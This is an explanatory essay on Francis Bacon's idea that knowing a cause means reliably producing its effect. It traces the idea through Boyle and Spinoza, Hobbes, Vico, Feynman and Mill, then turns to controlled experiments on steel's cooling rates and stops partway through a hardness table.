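# Bacon's criterion that knowledge means reliably reproducing an effect, and its limits outside the laboratory

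## What did Bacon say about knowing causes and producing effects?

Bacon's criterion is that we show real knowledge of a cause by reliably producing its effect. A blunter modern version is that we know something when we can recreate it on demand. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon (1561–1626), an English lawyer and politician who wanted to rebuild the study of nature on observation and experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Bacon*, he rose under James I to be Lord Chancellor, lost his offices in 1621 when Parliament impeached him for corruption, and spent his last five years on philosophy.

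His main work on method, the *Novum Organum* ("New Organon"), came out in Latin in 1620. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who put it into modern English as *The New Organon* (2005), explains that "Organon" is the usual title for Aristotle's works on logic, which Bacon aimed to replace. The book is part of Bacon's six-part plan for a fresh start in the sciences, and the only part he came near to finishing. It has two books of numbered aphorisms, so II.4 means the fourth aphorism of the second book.

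### Cause, effect and control

Suppose a cook mixes two bowls of dough, one with yeast and one without, and an hour later only the dough with yeast has risen. The rising is the effect, meaning a change or property that follows when certain conditions are met. The yeast is the supposed cause, meaning the condition that produces the effect.

Suppose, though, that the yeasted bowl stood beside a warm oven and the other bowl in a cold pantry. The cook cannot tell whether the yeast or the warmth caused the result. Warmth here is a confounder, an uncontrolled influence that varies along with the supposed cause and could itself explain the result. The remedy is control, which means removing or holding fixed every influence on the result except the one under study. The cook would use the same flour and water for both bowls and leave them on the same shelf at the same hour. A replication is a new,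 independent attempt to obtain an effect that somebody else has reported, such as a neighbour following the recipe in another kitchen.

### Knowledge and power

Most of the criterion comes from aphorism I.3 of *The New Organon*. Bacon holds there that human knowledge and human power meet, because "where the cause is not known the effect cannot be produced". He adds that people can command nature only by obeying it, and that whatever counts as the cause in thought counts as the rule in practice. For example, the fact that yeast makes dough rise can be restated as a rule: to make dough rise, add yeast. Bacon explains what he means by obeying nature in the next aphorism, I.4, where he says that people can only bring bodies together or pull them apart, as a cook does in adding yeast to dough, and nature does the rest from within.

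Bacon claims in I.3 that producing an effect requires knowing its cause. If he is right, we can infer that someone who produces an effect knows its cause, but we can't infer ignorance from failure, because he does not claim there that knowing a cause is enough to produce its effect.

The sentence in I.3 of *The New Organon* is also too strong as it stands, and Bacon himself gives counterexamples. He grants in I.109 that people found gunpowder, silk and the magnet by accident, and he complains in I.8 that the useful works of his day owed more to chance than to science. I.3 fits these cases only if it is about producing an effect deliberately, by a rule. The second book discusses what a good rule would look like.

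### Properties and forms

In Aphorism II.1, Bacon says the task of human power is to give a body a new "nature", his word for a property such as heat, whiteness or weight. The task of human knowledge is to discover the form of a given property. By "form" he means the underlying law or structure that is present whenever the property is present and absent whenever it is absent, so the form of heat is the same thing as the law of heat. Platonists and Aristotelians had used "form" for an ideal or an essence, and Bacon kept the word because readers knew it.

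Bacon needed the notion because the other causes seemed to him too shallow. Aristotle's followers recognised four: what a thing consists of (the material cause), what makes it the kind of thing it is (formal), what brings it about (efficient) and what it is for (final). Bacon thought final causes harmful except in the study of human action. He thought material and efficient causes, as people then investigated them, were superficial. Bennett illustrates the complaint with a candle in his notes to Bacon's *Nature's Hidden Processes and Structures* (2019), a modern-English text of II.1–9. Everyone can see that flame melts wax. This gives the efficient and material causes but leaves out what happens inside the wax on a scale too small to see.

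In Novum Organum II.3, Bacon calls a man's knowledge imperfect if he knows the cause of whiteness or heat in only certain materials, and his power imperfect if he can produce the property in only some of the materials capable of taking it. Someone who knows only that fire heats things can heat a great deal, but he won't know why rubbing wood or sprinkling water on quicklime also produces heat. Knowledge of the form of heat would cover all of these cases, however different they look, and Bacon expected such knowledge to lead to effects that neither chance nor patient trial would ever have produced.

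### Turning silver yellow

Bacon states most precisely what he wanted in Aphorism II.4. He writes that the roads to power and to knowledge are nearly the same, but that people have a bad habit of dwelling on abstractions, so it is safer to begin from practice. He therefore asks what sort of instruction someone would most want if they wished to give silver the yellow colour of gold or to increase its weight. He answers that the rule should be certain, free, and "disposing or leading to action".

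Certainty means that the rule must not fail when tried. A recipe that yellows one bar of silver but leaves the next one white is not certain.

Freedom means that the rule must not tie the user to one set of means. A recipe might work every time but require a powder from a single mine. Someone without the powder can't follow the recipe, even if something in his workshop could replace it, because he can't tell from the recipe what the powder contributes.

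Finally, a rule is practicable if it directs the user to something easier than what he set out to do. Bennett's gloss illustrates this with a useless instruction: to make the silver yellow like gold, make it yellow like gold. "Make the silver heavier" likewise only restates the goal, when the user needs to be told of a change he can already make.

Bacon then asserts that finding such a rule is the same thing as finding the form, and he gives the form three marks which line up with the three requirements. Write F for the form and N for the property:

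- Where F is present, N infallibly follows. This makes the rule certain.
- Where F is taken away, N vanishes, so that nothing has N without having F. This makes the rule free, since every possible way of producing N must work by producing F.
- F is a special case of something more general and better understood. This makes the rule practicable, since it connects the unfamiliar property to something people can already handle.

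In modern terms, the form F is both sufficient and necessary for the nature N. (Bennett points out that Bacon mistakenly attaches "always present when the nature is present" to the first mark, though it follows from the second. The argument still holds once this is corrected.) The aphorism ends with the line that later readers quote most when arguing with each other: "what in operation is most useful, that in knowledge is most true". In context, the line has a narrower meaning than it seems to. Usefulness and truth coincide because the same discovery, the form, answers both the craftsman's question and the philosopher's. Whether Bacon meant anything bolder is disputed.

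Bacon follows the silver example with one about gold in II.5, where he describes gold as a bundle of properties: yellow, heavy to a certain degree, malleable, not lost in fire, and so on. A person who knew the form of each property and how to produce it could try to join them all in one body to turn it into gold. Bacon admits that this would be hard, because so many properties do not readily come together outside the ordinary course of nature.

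### The search for the form of heat

Bacon tried his method at length on one property, heat. In *The New Organon* (II.11), he began with a "table of essence and presence", which lists twenty-seven kinds of thing that are hot or act as if they were, including the sun's rays, flame, boiling liquids, sparks from flint, wood rubbed hard, damp hay, quicklime with water, iron dissolving in acid, the insides of animals and fresh horse dung. He chose materials as unlike one another as he could, so that whatever they all share might be the form of heat.

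Bacon next makes a table of absence. A full list of things that are not hot would never end, so in *Aphorism Concerning the Interpretation of Nature* (Bennett's version of II.10–14) he pairs each hot thing with the most similar thing that is not hot. The sun's and moon's rays are both light from the sky, but only the sun's are warm. Iron heats up violently as it dissolves in nitric acid, but lead in the same acid does not. These pairs come close to controlled comparisons, a pattern John Stuart Mill later made famous as the method of difference. Other pairs are less controlled. Bacon also compares iron with gold, which dissolves without heat, but gold needs a different acid, so the change of acid could explain the result.

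The last is a table of degrees, in which he ranks cases by how hot they are or records what makes something hotter. He notes that animals warm up with exercise, bellows make a weak fire hotter, and an anvil grows hot under the hammer. He also gives instructions for a simple thermometer, an upturned flask of air standing in water. He considers touch a poor guide, since tepid water feels hotter to a cold hand than to a hot one.

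Bacon then uses the tables to eliminate candidates for the form of heat. He rules out a property if even one hot thing lacks it, one cold thing has it, or in one case it grows while the heat shrinks. In II.18 he rejects light, because boiling water is hot without shining and moonlight shines without heat. He rejects thinness of substance, because dense gold can be very hot and air stays thin however cold it gets. He rejects anything peculiar to the heavens, because ordinary fire is hot. He lists fourteen such rejections, only as examples.

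In II.20 Bacon draws a provisional conclusion from the tables, which he calls the "First Vintage". He concludes that heat is a kind of motion, the explanation left after his exclusions. A body's small particles push to expand, but something checks them and drives them back, and the struggle is quick and violent. The expansion also tends upward. He then restates the definition as an instruction. If you excite an expanding motion in any body and hold it back so that it succeeds in one part and fails in another, "you will undoubtedly generate heat", whether the body is animal, vegetable or mineral, dense or thin, bright or dark. This applies I.3 to a real property, since the cause in the definition becomes the rule for producing heat.

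Bacon's conclusion about heat was partly right. Physicists now agree that heat has to do with the motion of small particles, a remarkable conclusion to have reached in 1620 from evidence such as hay and horse dung. They do not accept his claim that heat tends upward. His evidence was that a poker held upright in the fire by its top end burns the hand sooner than one put in from the side or from below. But hot air and flame rise around the upright poker, a confounder he did not remove. He did propose a better test with cold, in which two identical rods are slightly warmed and a sponge soaked in snow-water is placed at the top of one and the bottom of the other, to see which rod's far end cools sooner. Only the sponge's position differs. He predicts the result but reports no trial.

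The recipe for heat has the same weakness. Bacon derives it from his definition and does not describe anyone following it. By his three requirements, it does well on certainty and freedom, at least on paper, but worse on practicability, because he gives no procedure for repressing expansion in some particles while letting it proceed in others. Rubbing or hammering would presumably work, but people already knew that both produced heat.

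After the tables, Bacon admits that he has often had to use tradition and hearsay in place of tested cases, such as the claim in one entry that the severest cold arrives at the full moon. This is why so many entries end with advice to try an experiment. In II.19 he adds that exclusion cannot be complete at the beginning, because it works by rejecting simple properties, and nobody yet has sound notions of what those are. Without those notions, the right answer may not be among the candidates, in which case elimination cannot find it.

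### Light, fruit and the alchemists

In I.99 Bacon values experiments more for the causes they reveal than for what they produce, though a reader who knew only I.3 might expect the opposite. Craftsmen, he observes, do plenty of experiments but care only for those that bear on the job in hand, which he calls experiments of fruit. The sciences lack experiments of light, which have no use in themselves and serve only to discover causes. Such experiments "never miss or fail", because they settle the question whichever way they turn out. If a goldsmith heats silver with some salt and gets no yellow, the experiment is useless for his work, but it would still show someone studying yellowness that, under those conditions, the salt has nothing to do with it.

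So an experiment that produces no effect can still add to knowledge, and for a time Bacon wanted mostly this kind. In I.121 he compares himself with God, who made only light on the first day of creation. In I.103 and I.117 he describes working up from experiments to causes, then down from causes to new experiments and works. The ability to produce effects is a test for the way down. He compares people who stop on the way up to take a useful result with Atalanta, the runner in the Greek story who lost her race by turning aside for golden apples.

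Bacon thought the alchemists lacked a method that would let the same person, or somebody else, get a result again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had already made this charge in a manuscript of 1603 against alchemy, magic and astrology, whose practitioners had occasional insights but no strategy for reproducing the effects they were after. He did not object to the alchemists' ambition, and he chose one of their projects, giving silver the colour of gold, as his model of a practical problem. In I.122 Bacon claims that his own procedure makes results easier to repeat. He compares it to a pair of compasses, which lets nearly anyone draw a decent circle, when only a few people have the eye and the steady hand to do it without them. This passage is closer to the idea of replication than any of those on cause and power.

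### The modern wording

"Reliably reproducing an effect" is a later paraphrase and not Bacon's phrase. It keeps the link between knowing and doing from I.3, and the demand from II.4 that a rule should not fail when somebody tries it. It also keeps something of I.124, where he values practical works more as "pledges of truth" than for the comforts they bring. It leaves out a good deal:

- The form. Bacon wanted the law behind a property. The paraphrase asks only for the property itself, again and again, and a recipe that nobody understands can meet that.
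- Freedom of means and range of materials. A laboratory that gets its effect every time, with one instrument and one substance, satisfies the modern wording. By II.3 its knowledge is still imperfect.
- Absence. Bacon's form has to make the property vanish when it is taken away, while the paraphrase covers only bringing the property about.
- Experiments of light, which teach something even when no effect appears.

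In one respect, though, the paraphrase is less strict than Bacon. "Reliably" allows for an occasional failure, but Bacon says "infallibly", and he rejected a candidate after a single contrary instance. The paraphrase also doesn't cover things nobody can produce. In II.5, Bacon makes an exception for these, counting the heavenly bodies among the things people can know but cannot act on.

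## Did Bacon mean that to know a thing is to be able to make it?

Bacon tied knowing to making, but he could have meant several things by it. He may have meant that knowing a thing is the same as being able to make it, so nobody knows what gold is until they can make some. He may have meant that making is a test of knowledge, just as solving a new problem shows that a pupil understands long division. Or he may have meant that people should want knowledge for its own sake, with useful works as a by-product.

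The choice between these readings matters most for things nobody can make, such as stars. If knowing consists in making, nobody knows anything about them. If making is a test of knowledge, people may know a good deal about stars but have to check it in some other way. If making is only a by-product of knowledge, stars raise no difficulty, but a working recipe is weak evidence that its user knows anything.

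### What the aphorisms support

The case for equating knowing with making starts from the end of II.4, where Bacon matches what is most useful in practice with what is most true in knowledge. Around 1603, in a manuscript quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Valerius Terminus*, he had similarly described the purpose of knowledge as "a discovery of all operations and possibilities of operations", from immortality (if people could get it) down to the humblest craft. But that passage is about what knowledge is for. A doctor studies diseases to cure them, and can still know a lot about a disease that nobody can cure.

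I.124 looks like better evidence in James Spedding's nineteenth-century translation of the *New Organon*, which reads "Truth, therefore, and utility are here the very same things". But Spedding admitted in a footnote that the Latin words, *ipsissimae res*, cannot properly have that meaning, though he thought Bacon must have intended it. More literally, they mean "the very things themselves". On that rendering, Bacon claims only that things as they really are supply both truth and usefulness, which is a much weaker claim than that knowing is making.

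Bacon closely linked knowing a thing to being able to make it because of the theory of matter behind his plan for making gold property by property. Garber (2021), in *Bacon's Metaphysical Method*, explains that on this theory a body is nothing more than its basic properties combined, so full knowledge of gold would include the means of making it. Without the theory, the link is looser. A modern chemist knows that gold is the element with seventy-nine protons in each atom, and therefore knows that no furnace or acid will produce it from silver.

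Bacon never quite merges knowing and making even on his own theory. In II.1 he gives power and knowledge separate tasks, and in II.5 he allows that we can know the heavenly bodies although we can't operate on them or change them. He also suggests there how we could come to know them, which is through general truths about properties that the heavens share with other things. His example is the daily turning of the sky. He thinks nobody can settle whether the earth or the heavens really rotate without first understanding spontaneous rotation in general. A defender of the view that knowing is making could seize on this and reply that the astronomer's knowledge is really a power over rotating things here on earth. Perhaps so, but that power would not be the ability to make a planet, and Bacon still counts the astronomer as knowing about planets. (Whether astronomy defeats the criterion altogether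 is a separate matter.)

The idea of a test fits the aphorisms better. In I.124 Bacon calls works "pledges of truth". A pledge is something a borrower hands over as security for a loan, and the lender wants it because it guarantees something else. In II.4 he likens practice to a seal that stamps the theoretical part of a science. People use seals to show that a document is authentic, which again suggests a test. But a seal also shapes the wax, and Bacon wants scientists to start from practical questions so that their theories don't drift into abstraction. Practice therefore affects which theories people come up with as well as which ones they keep.

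Bacon ranks knowing above using. In I.124 he agrees with imagined critics who say that contemplating truth is nobler than producing useful things. In I.129 he writes that contemplating things as they are is "in itself more worthy than all the fruit of inventions". He compares this to light, which helps us to walk, read and recognise one another, although seeing it is finer than any of its uses. So he doesn't think inventions are the whole point of knowledge. But he doesn't think they are mere by-products either, because he calls them pledges, and a pledge has to guarantee something. He also needed works to win people over, and he admits in I.128 that his philosophy "cannot be brought down to common apprehension save by effects and works only".

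The most consistent reading is that Bacon valued knowledge for itself and treated making as the best test of it wherever people can make anything. The criterion is Bacon's only if producing an effect is taken as evidence of knowledge, rather than as the knowledge itself.

### The "maker's knowledge" reading

The historian of philosophy Antonio Pérez-Ramos took the connection further in his 1988 book *Francis Bacon's Idea of Science and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*. According to the publisher's summary on The Great Thinkers' page for the book, he places Bacon among philosophers who saw an "intimate relation between objects of cognition and objects of construction" and who thought of the human knower as fundamentally a maker. On this interpretation, a Baconian form is close to a rule of action. To understand the form of heat is to understand what one would have to do to heat a body.

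This explains why Bacon works out what a form is by asking what instruction a craftsman would want, and why he turns his definition of heat straight into a recipe. It also fits his remark in I.129 that discoveries are like new creations, and imitations of God's works.

One of Stephen Gaukroger's two objections concerns the slogan that knowledge is power, which later readers distilled from passages like I.3. In a review of Gaukroger's 2001 book, *Francis Bacon and the Transformation of Early-Modern Philosophy*, Montuschi reports that Gaukroger takes the slogan to be about power, not knowledge. On this reading, Bacon, a working politician, wanted rulers to see how much they could gain from sound learning, and his model was Machiavelli, not Plato. If Gaukroger is right, the slogan doesn't give us a definition of knowledge. The objection is weaker against II.4, where Bacon discusses silver and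 the rules for changing it and doesn't mention rulers.

Gaukroger's other ground is certainty. Philosophers who say that we know best what we have made usually want to explain why some knowledge is certain, and he doubts that Bacon was after the same thing. Bacon's first requirement of a rule in II.4 is that it be "certain", but he means that it shouldn't fail when somebody tries it. This is a weaker requirement than the geometer's, which is that nobody who accepts the axioms can deny the conclusion. So Gaukroger is right that there is a difference.

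In an article on the role of mechanics in Bacon's project, Sophie Weeks makes the more searching criticism that the phrase "maker's knowledge" runs together several kinds of making that serve different purposes at different stages. Bacon collects reports of what craftsmen already do as raw material. In what he calls *experientia literata*, or learned experience, an investigator moves methodically from one experiment to another before having any theory. Once the investigator has a general principle, he uses it to devise new experiments that refine it. If we think of works only as products of knowledge, we overlook the ones that help people find the forms in the first place. Bacon's study of heat supports her view. People had been slaking quicklime and hammering iron for centuries without knowing what heat was, and he used their results as evidence.

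In a harsh review of Pérez-Ramos's book, Richard Kennington took its thesis to be simply that knowing is making, and Pérez-Ramos did write that "to know, in brief, means to make". Defenders of the book say that a few sentences like this overstate a subtler case, and that elsewhere Pérez-Ramos claims only that operation is part of Bacon's notion of knowledge. This seems a fair reply to Kennington, but it doesn't answer Weeks's point, because even with the more careful claim, Pérez-Ramos has to explain how making can help someone who doesn't yet know.

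### Taking saltpetre apart and putting it back

In the 1660s Robert Boyle and Baruch Spinoza disagreed about how much you can prove by successfully making something. Boyle, an English chemist in the circle that took up Bacon's plans for cooperative research, published an essay on saltpetre, or nitre, the main ingredient of gunpowder. He and Spinoza, who was then living in the Dutch village of Rijnsburg, probably never met. Henry Oldenburg, an active member of the new Royal Society in London, had visited Spinoza in 1661 and sent him Boyle's essays in Latin, since Spinoza could not read English. Spinoza answered with a commentary that fills twenty-one pages in the standard edition of his works, compared with five for his letters to Oldenburg about his own metaphysics.

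Harrop (2022), in *Essence, Experiment, and Underdetermination in the Spinoza-Boyle Correspondence*, quotes a summary of Boyle's experiment. Boyle melted nitre in a crucible and dropped in a live coal, which set it burning. He kept adding coals until it would no longer catch, then heated the mixture until the volatile part had gone. This left a solid, "fixed nitre", now called potassium carbonate. He dissolved half of it in water and added drops of "spirit of nitre", or nitric acid, until the fizzing stopped. He treated the other half the same way but without dissolving it first, then left both by an open window to evaporate. The dissolved portion gave crystals of nitre within a few hours. The other crystallised very slowly, but it also gave nitre once he had added water and let it evaporate.

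Boyle drew two conclusions. The university philosophy of the time explained what a thing is by its "substantial form", something over and above its material parts that makes nitre nitre. (Bacon's forms are different, being laws or structures.) Boyle reasoned that taking nitre apart should destroy its substantial form, so reuniting the parts shouldn't be enough to bring nitre back. Since it was enough, he concluded that substantial forms explain nothing. He also concluded that the size, shape, motion and arrangement of small particles can account for the qualities we notice in a substance, such as its taste. Harrop points out that the two conclusions are independent. Boyle could have been right about substantial forms and wrong about particles.

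The argument depends on whether the nitre had really separated into two different substances, which Spinoza thought Boyle had not shown. Spinoza's simpler explanation was that nitre and spirit of nitre are the same substance, with its particles at rest in nitre and moving in spirit of nitre, and that fixed nitre is just an impurity. Toth (2024), in *The possibility of knowing the essence of bodies through scientific experiments*, describes how Spinoza later compared them to water and steam, which look and behave quite differently but are one substance. Spinoza also did his own experiments, and reported cautiously that they "seem" to confirm his account. He said Boyle still needed to show that spirit of nitre can't form crystals without the alkaline salt (the fixed nitre).

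Boyle replied, in a letter from Oldenburg, that his experiment was more than enough. Analysis had broken nitre into parts that differed from each other and from the whole, and reuniting them had restored it with only a little of the original weight missing. He added that he had shown *that* this happens and had not discussed *how*, which Spinoza was guessing about.

Spinoza replied that it had never been his job to prove that fixed nitre was an impurity. He had only supposed it, to see how Boyle would show otherwise. He was also unpersuaded by the evidence from weight, because a tiny quantity of dye can colour a thing without making it noticeably heavier. In the same way, some matter too fine to detect might have got into the experiment as a confounder and caused the heat Boyle reported.

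Scholars disagree about how deep Spinoza's doubts went. Harrop thinks Spinoza believed that experiments can never reveal what a thing essentially is, because more than one theory will always fit the results. In Harrop's example, measurements of gravity fit a law in which the pull between two bodies falls off with the square of the distance, but since every measurement has some error, they also fit a law in which the power is very slightly more than two. On this view, no further experiment could have settled the nitre question. Toth thinks Spinoza was asking for what Bacon called a crucial instance, an experiment that decides between rival explanations. He argues that an experiment can show that two samples differ in nature even if nobody knows what either nature is, just as one can tell a circle from a square without knowing the formula for a circle.

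Toth has the better account of this exchange. If Spinoza had thought that no experiment could help, he would have had no honest reason to tell Boyle which one to do next. Harrop's strongest evidence comes from elsewhere, chiefly a letter to Simon de Vries in which Spinoza writes that "experience does not teach any essences of things". That letter can be reconciled with the advice to Boyle, since Spinoza may have thought that experiments could show whether spirit of nitre is nitre but doubted that they could show what nitre is.

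Modern chemistry shows that Boyle and Spinoza were each partly right. Boyle was right that spirit of nitre (nitric acid) is not nitre (potassium nitrate), since it contains no potassium and must gain some to become nitre. Fixed nitre (potassium carbonate) supplies that potassium, so it is not an impurity. But Spinoza was right to suspect that something had got in from outside. Fixed nitre contains carbon, which nitre does not, and that carbon came from the coals Boyle had thrown into the crucible. The fizzing was carbon dioxide escaping. The nitrogen in the original nitre had also escaped, mostly as gas, and the acid Boyle added supplied new nitrogen. He did get nitre at the end, but what he took for its parts were partly products of his own procedure.

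Boyle could make nitre, and anyone who follows his steps today will make it too. His success was good evidence that fixed nitre and spirit of nitre together yield nitre, but it did not show why they do, and he was mistaken about part of the reason. Spinoza wanted a trial that left out the fixed nitre, to see whether crystals still formed. No number of successful repetitions of Boyle's recipe would have answered him, but a single well-run trial without the fixed nitre might have. Bacon's definition of a form calls for both kinds of trial, so someone who produces an effect but never tries withholding the supposed cause has applied only half of Bacon's test.

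### Hobbes, Vico and the things people have made

Thomas Hobbes, the English political philosopher, took Bacon's idea in a different direction. In *De corpore* (1655) he wrote that "the end of all knowledge is power", and explained that philosophy should let us produce effects like the ones we have in mind, as far as our materials and strength allow. This is close to Bacon, but Hobbes also made a distinction that Bacon had not, between subjects where making gives us a special certainty and subjects where it does not. We can prove things in geometry, he thought, because we draw the figures ourselves and so know how they come about. The same is true of politics, because people make the laws and agreements on which justice depends. But we did not make natural bodies, so in physics we have to reason back from effects to causes that might have produced them.

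Giambattista Vico (1668–1744), a professor of rhetoric in Naples, went further. In *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians* (1710) he argued, against Descartes, that we know a thing by having made it, not by having a clear and distinct idea of it. He summed this up as *verum ipsum factum*, "the true is the made", and held that the two words are interchangeable. On this view only God fully knows nature, because God made it, but people fully know the things that people make. Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* lists these as artefacts, languages, legal codes, theorems, games, myths, religions and poems.

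Vico thought that when we reproduce a natural phenomenon in an experiment, we repeat some of what God did in creating it, on an infinitely smaller scale, and so partly understand it. That understanding is enough for prediction and control but never for complete knowledge. In his later *New Science* he applied the principle to history, arguing that people can know how the world of nations came about because they made it, including its laws, customs and institutions.

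This almost reverses Bacon's view of what we can know best. Bacon expected the study of nature to yield the firmest results. He says in I.127 that his method also covers anger, fear and politics, but he nowhere suggests that human affairs are easier to know because humans make them. Vico thought they are, and that our knowledge of the natural world must remain partial. The difference is sharpest for the heavens, which Bacon could count among the things we know without operating on them. Vico's principle does not allow that exception.

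Bacon and Vico both linked knowing to making, but they came to very different conclusions, mainly because they meant different things by "making". For Bacon, it is something an investigator does to find or check a cause, and he must be able to do it again. The goldsmith's rule must work on the next bar of silver. For Vico, it matters that somebody brought the thing into being. The Latin *factum* means "made" or "done", a finished act. The Romans made Roman law once, over several centuries, and nobody can make it again to see whether it comes out the same. Knowledge of it can therefore be Vico's kind of maker's knowledge but cannot pass Bacon's test.

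Unlike a chemist who prepares nitre, a historian of Rome has made no part of what she studies. Vico answers that she shares a human mind with the people who made Rome, and can find in her own mind the needs and ways of thinking that led them to act. Esposito quotes a scholar who describes this as seeing an activity "from inside", in terms of human goals and aspirations, whereas a physicist correlates events from outside.

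This is a real advantage, but it isn't clear that it gives knowledge of causes. People often don't know what they are bringing about. Those who first lent money at interest were not trying to create a banking system, and they could have explained little about how one works. Vico himself remarks in the *New Science* that what nations end up with often runs against what its makers intended, and he credits the outcome to providence. But if the makers did not understand the result, it is hard to see how being of the same species would let us understand it. Vico's principle helps the historian grasp why somebody did something, but it is much weaker on why things turned out as they did.

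The two men also wanted different things from knowledge. Esposito stresses that Bacon wanted the sciences to improve material life and expected steady progress from a sound method. Vico thought that technical power without wisdom marked a society in decline, and that civilisations were liable to slide back into earlier stages. He wanted knowledge to help people understand themselves and stay humble about how much they could know.

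Neither man invented the link between making and knowing. Esposito traces it from Hippocrates and his followers in the fifth century BC, through the Renaissance, to the Marxists and the American pragmatists. He is wary of treating this as a single line of descent, which he thinks earlier Marxist historians did to make the story lead up to Marx. Hippocrates' craft, Bacon's "works" and Marx's "production" are different notions, and thinkers in different places reinvented the idea to suit their own needs. Esposito takes up a suggestion by Max Fisch, who translated Vico and studied the pragmatists. Fisch thought the pragmatists had probably never read Vico, but resembled him because they too were attacking the view that to know something is to hold an accurate picture of it in the mind.

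### Feynman's blackboard

The best-known modern version of the idea is a sentence that was on the American physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard at the California Institute of Technology when he died in 1988: "What I cannot create, I do not understand". In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced the first bacterial cell to run on a chemically synthesised genome. The team had encoded messages in the DNA, including a slight misquotation of Feynman's sentence: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." Esposito writes that this message prompted him to look into the history.

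Feynman's sentence reverses Bacon's logic, though people tend to treat it as a shorter version of Bacon's idea. Under I.3, failing to make a thing does not prove ignorance. For Feynman it does: someone who can't make a star does not understand stars, unless "create" means something looser than "build". It probably did for Feynman, a theorist who liked to work out results for himself from scratch and could do that for a star on a blackboard.

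The Venter team used the word "build" literally. They made a genome, copied almost entirely from an existing bacterium, and put it into a cell of a related species, where it replaced the cell's own. The cell grew and divided, though nobody knew what many of its genes did.

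## How does experimental control make a material's properties repeatable?

The Venter team had a working genome to copy. People who make steel or silicon usually start with one good batch and want the next one to match it. They need to know which of the many things that happened to the good batch made it good, so they can repeat them.

### Two cases alike in all but one respect

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), gave this search its standard rule, the method of difference. It compares a case where the effect occurs with one where it does not. If the two cases share every circumstance but one, and that one is present only where the effect occurs, then it is the cause of the effect or a necessary part of the cause.

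The rule eliminates any circumstance that both cases share, because a shared circumstance can't explain why they came out differently. If one circumstance is left, it made the difference, but if two are left, like the cook's yeast and warm oven, the comparison can't separate their effects.

A controlled comparison can identify a necessary part of a cause without identifying the rest. If someone strikes one match and leaves another unstruck in the same room, the comparison shows that striking made the first match light. It doesn't show that matches also need oxygen, because both matches had it. People may not notice that a shared condition is essential until they try the same thing where it is missing.

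Mill thought that nature very seldom supplies two cases that differ in only one respect. An experimenter can make such a pair by starting from a familiar situation and changing one thing so quickly that nothing else has time to change. His example is a bird taken from its cage and plunged into carbonic acid gas (carbon dioxide). After one or two repetitions, we can be confident that the gas suffocated it. The handling might still have killed the bird, but other experiments can settle that, such as handling a second bird in the same way and plunging it into ordinary air.

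He also thought artificial effects teach more than natural ones because we can take them "home with us" and study them in surroundings we know. People had watched thunderstorms for thousands of years and learned very little about electricity, but they learned far more once they could make sparks with a machine in a room.

### Finding the few conditions that matter

The method of difference is impossible to use if taken literally. If a smith heats two bars of steel an hour apart, the humidity and the positions of the planets have changed. Mill replied that chemists needn't record where the planets are, because slight experience shows that it makes no difference to their results. He added that it might have been wrong not to record them in an age when people believed in the influence of the heavens.

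This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how slight experience can rule out the planets, let alone all the irrelevant things that nobody has thought of. In *Science in a High-Dimensional World* (2021), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, johnswentworth offers an explanation. He imagines early scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope. The angle of the slope might matter, and so might the sled's weight, shape and material. For all they know, so might curses, the phase of the moon, or the feet of foxes running through the woods. There are billions of candidates, too many to test one at a time.

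The scientists control as much as they can. They run a standard sled with standard weights down a smooth board, treated in a standard way and set at a standard angle. They keep fixing more conditions until the sled reaches the same speed every time, which in the story takes about a dozen.

With those dozen conditions held fixed, the speed stayed the same while the moon went through its phases and foxes ran about. This steady result looks useless to anyone with a real sled and a real hill, but it rules out billions of possible influences on the speed at once, including ones nobody had listed. The scientists can then let the dozen conditions, such as weight, vary one at a time to see whether the speeds begin to scatter again. Each of these trials uses the method of difference.

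This is a good account of how a search for causes can finish, but a steady result rules out only conditions that varied during the trials. If every run took place in one valley, the altitude never changed, and the runs give no evidence about it. A steady result also can't rule out effects too small to show up in the measurements. If the speeds agree to within one percent, some ignored condition may still be shifting them by half a percent. And a condition can have no effect in one setting but matter in another. Damp air, for example, might not affect a sled on varnished wood but might affect one on snow.

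johnswentworth is careful on this last point. He says only that the same variables will "hopefully" settle the speed of other sleds on other hills, and that people may still have to measure the speed for each combination. To predict the speed at a new angle without measuring it, the scientists would need laws of motion and friction, which they can't get from a track at a single setting.

### From processing to structure to properties

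Materials scientists can keep the list of relevant conditions short because they think of processing as determining a material's internal structure, and structure as determining its properties. Processing is whatever a maker does to the material, such as melting, rolling, heating or cooling it. Structure is the arrangement of its atoms and crystals, and properties include hardness and electrical resistance. If this is right, a piece of metal's history, however long and complicated, matters only through the structure it left behind.

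Steel, the classic case, is iron with a small amount of carbon, from 0.04 to 2 per cent by weight according to MIT's handout *Heat Treatment of Plain Carbon and Low-Alloy Steels* (2004). Above 912 °C, pure iron forms crystals that can dissolve a good deal of carbon, and metallurgists call this solution austenite. In cooler iron the atoms pack differently, forming crystals called ferrite that can hold at most about 0.02 per cent carbon. Nearly all of the carbon in steel therefore has to come out of solution as the steel cools and ferrite forms.

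If the steel cools slowly, the carbon atoms have time to move and combine with some of the iron to form cementite, a compound that is harder to deform than the surrounding iron, called ferrite. The cementite and ferrite often form thin alternating layers, a structure called pearlite. If the steel cools very fast, as when a smith quenches it in water, the carbon is trapped in the iron crystals. In steel with 0.45 per cent carbon, the crystals then contain more than twenty times as much carbon as they can normally hold, which changes their shape. The result is martensite, which is very hard and brittle. Metalworkers usually temper it by reheating it gently, which removes some of the hardness and makes it much tougher.

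### One steel, three cooling rates

Lu, Chiu and Cheng (2025), in *Effects of Prior Microstructure on the Properties of Induction-Hardened JIS SCM440 Steel*, compared cooling rates while preparing pieces for a study of surface hardening. They machined steel bar into cylinders 15 mm across and 100 mm long, heated them at 30 °C a minute to 860 °C, and held them there for an hour. They kept enough carbon-bearing gas in the furnace to keep the hot steel from losing carbon from its surface.

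Then they cooled the cylinders at different rates. If each rate held down to room temperature, the slowest cylinders took nearly eleven hours, the middle ones an hour, and the fastest about five seconds.

| Cooling rate | Structure | Surface hardness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 °C a minute (in the furnace) | Coarse pearlite and ferrite | 80 HRB |
| 14 °C a minute (in air) | Fine pearlite, with ferrite at the grain boundaries | 92 HRB |
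| 167 °C a second (quenched), then tempered at 600 °C | Tempered martensite | 29 HRC |

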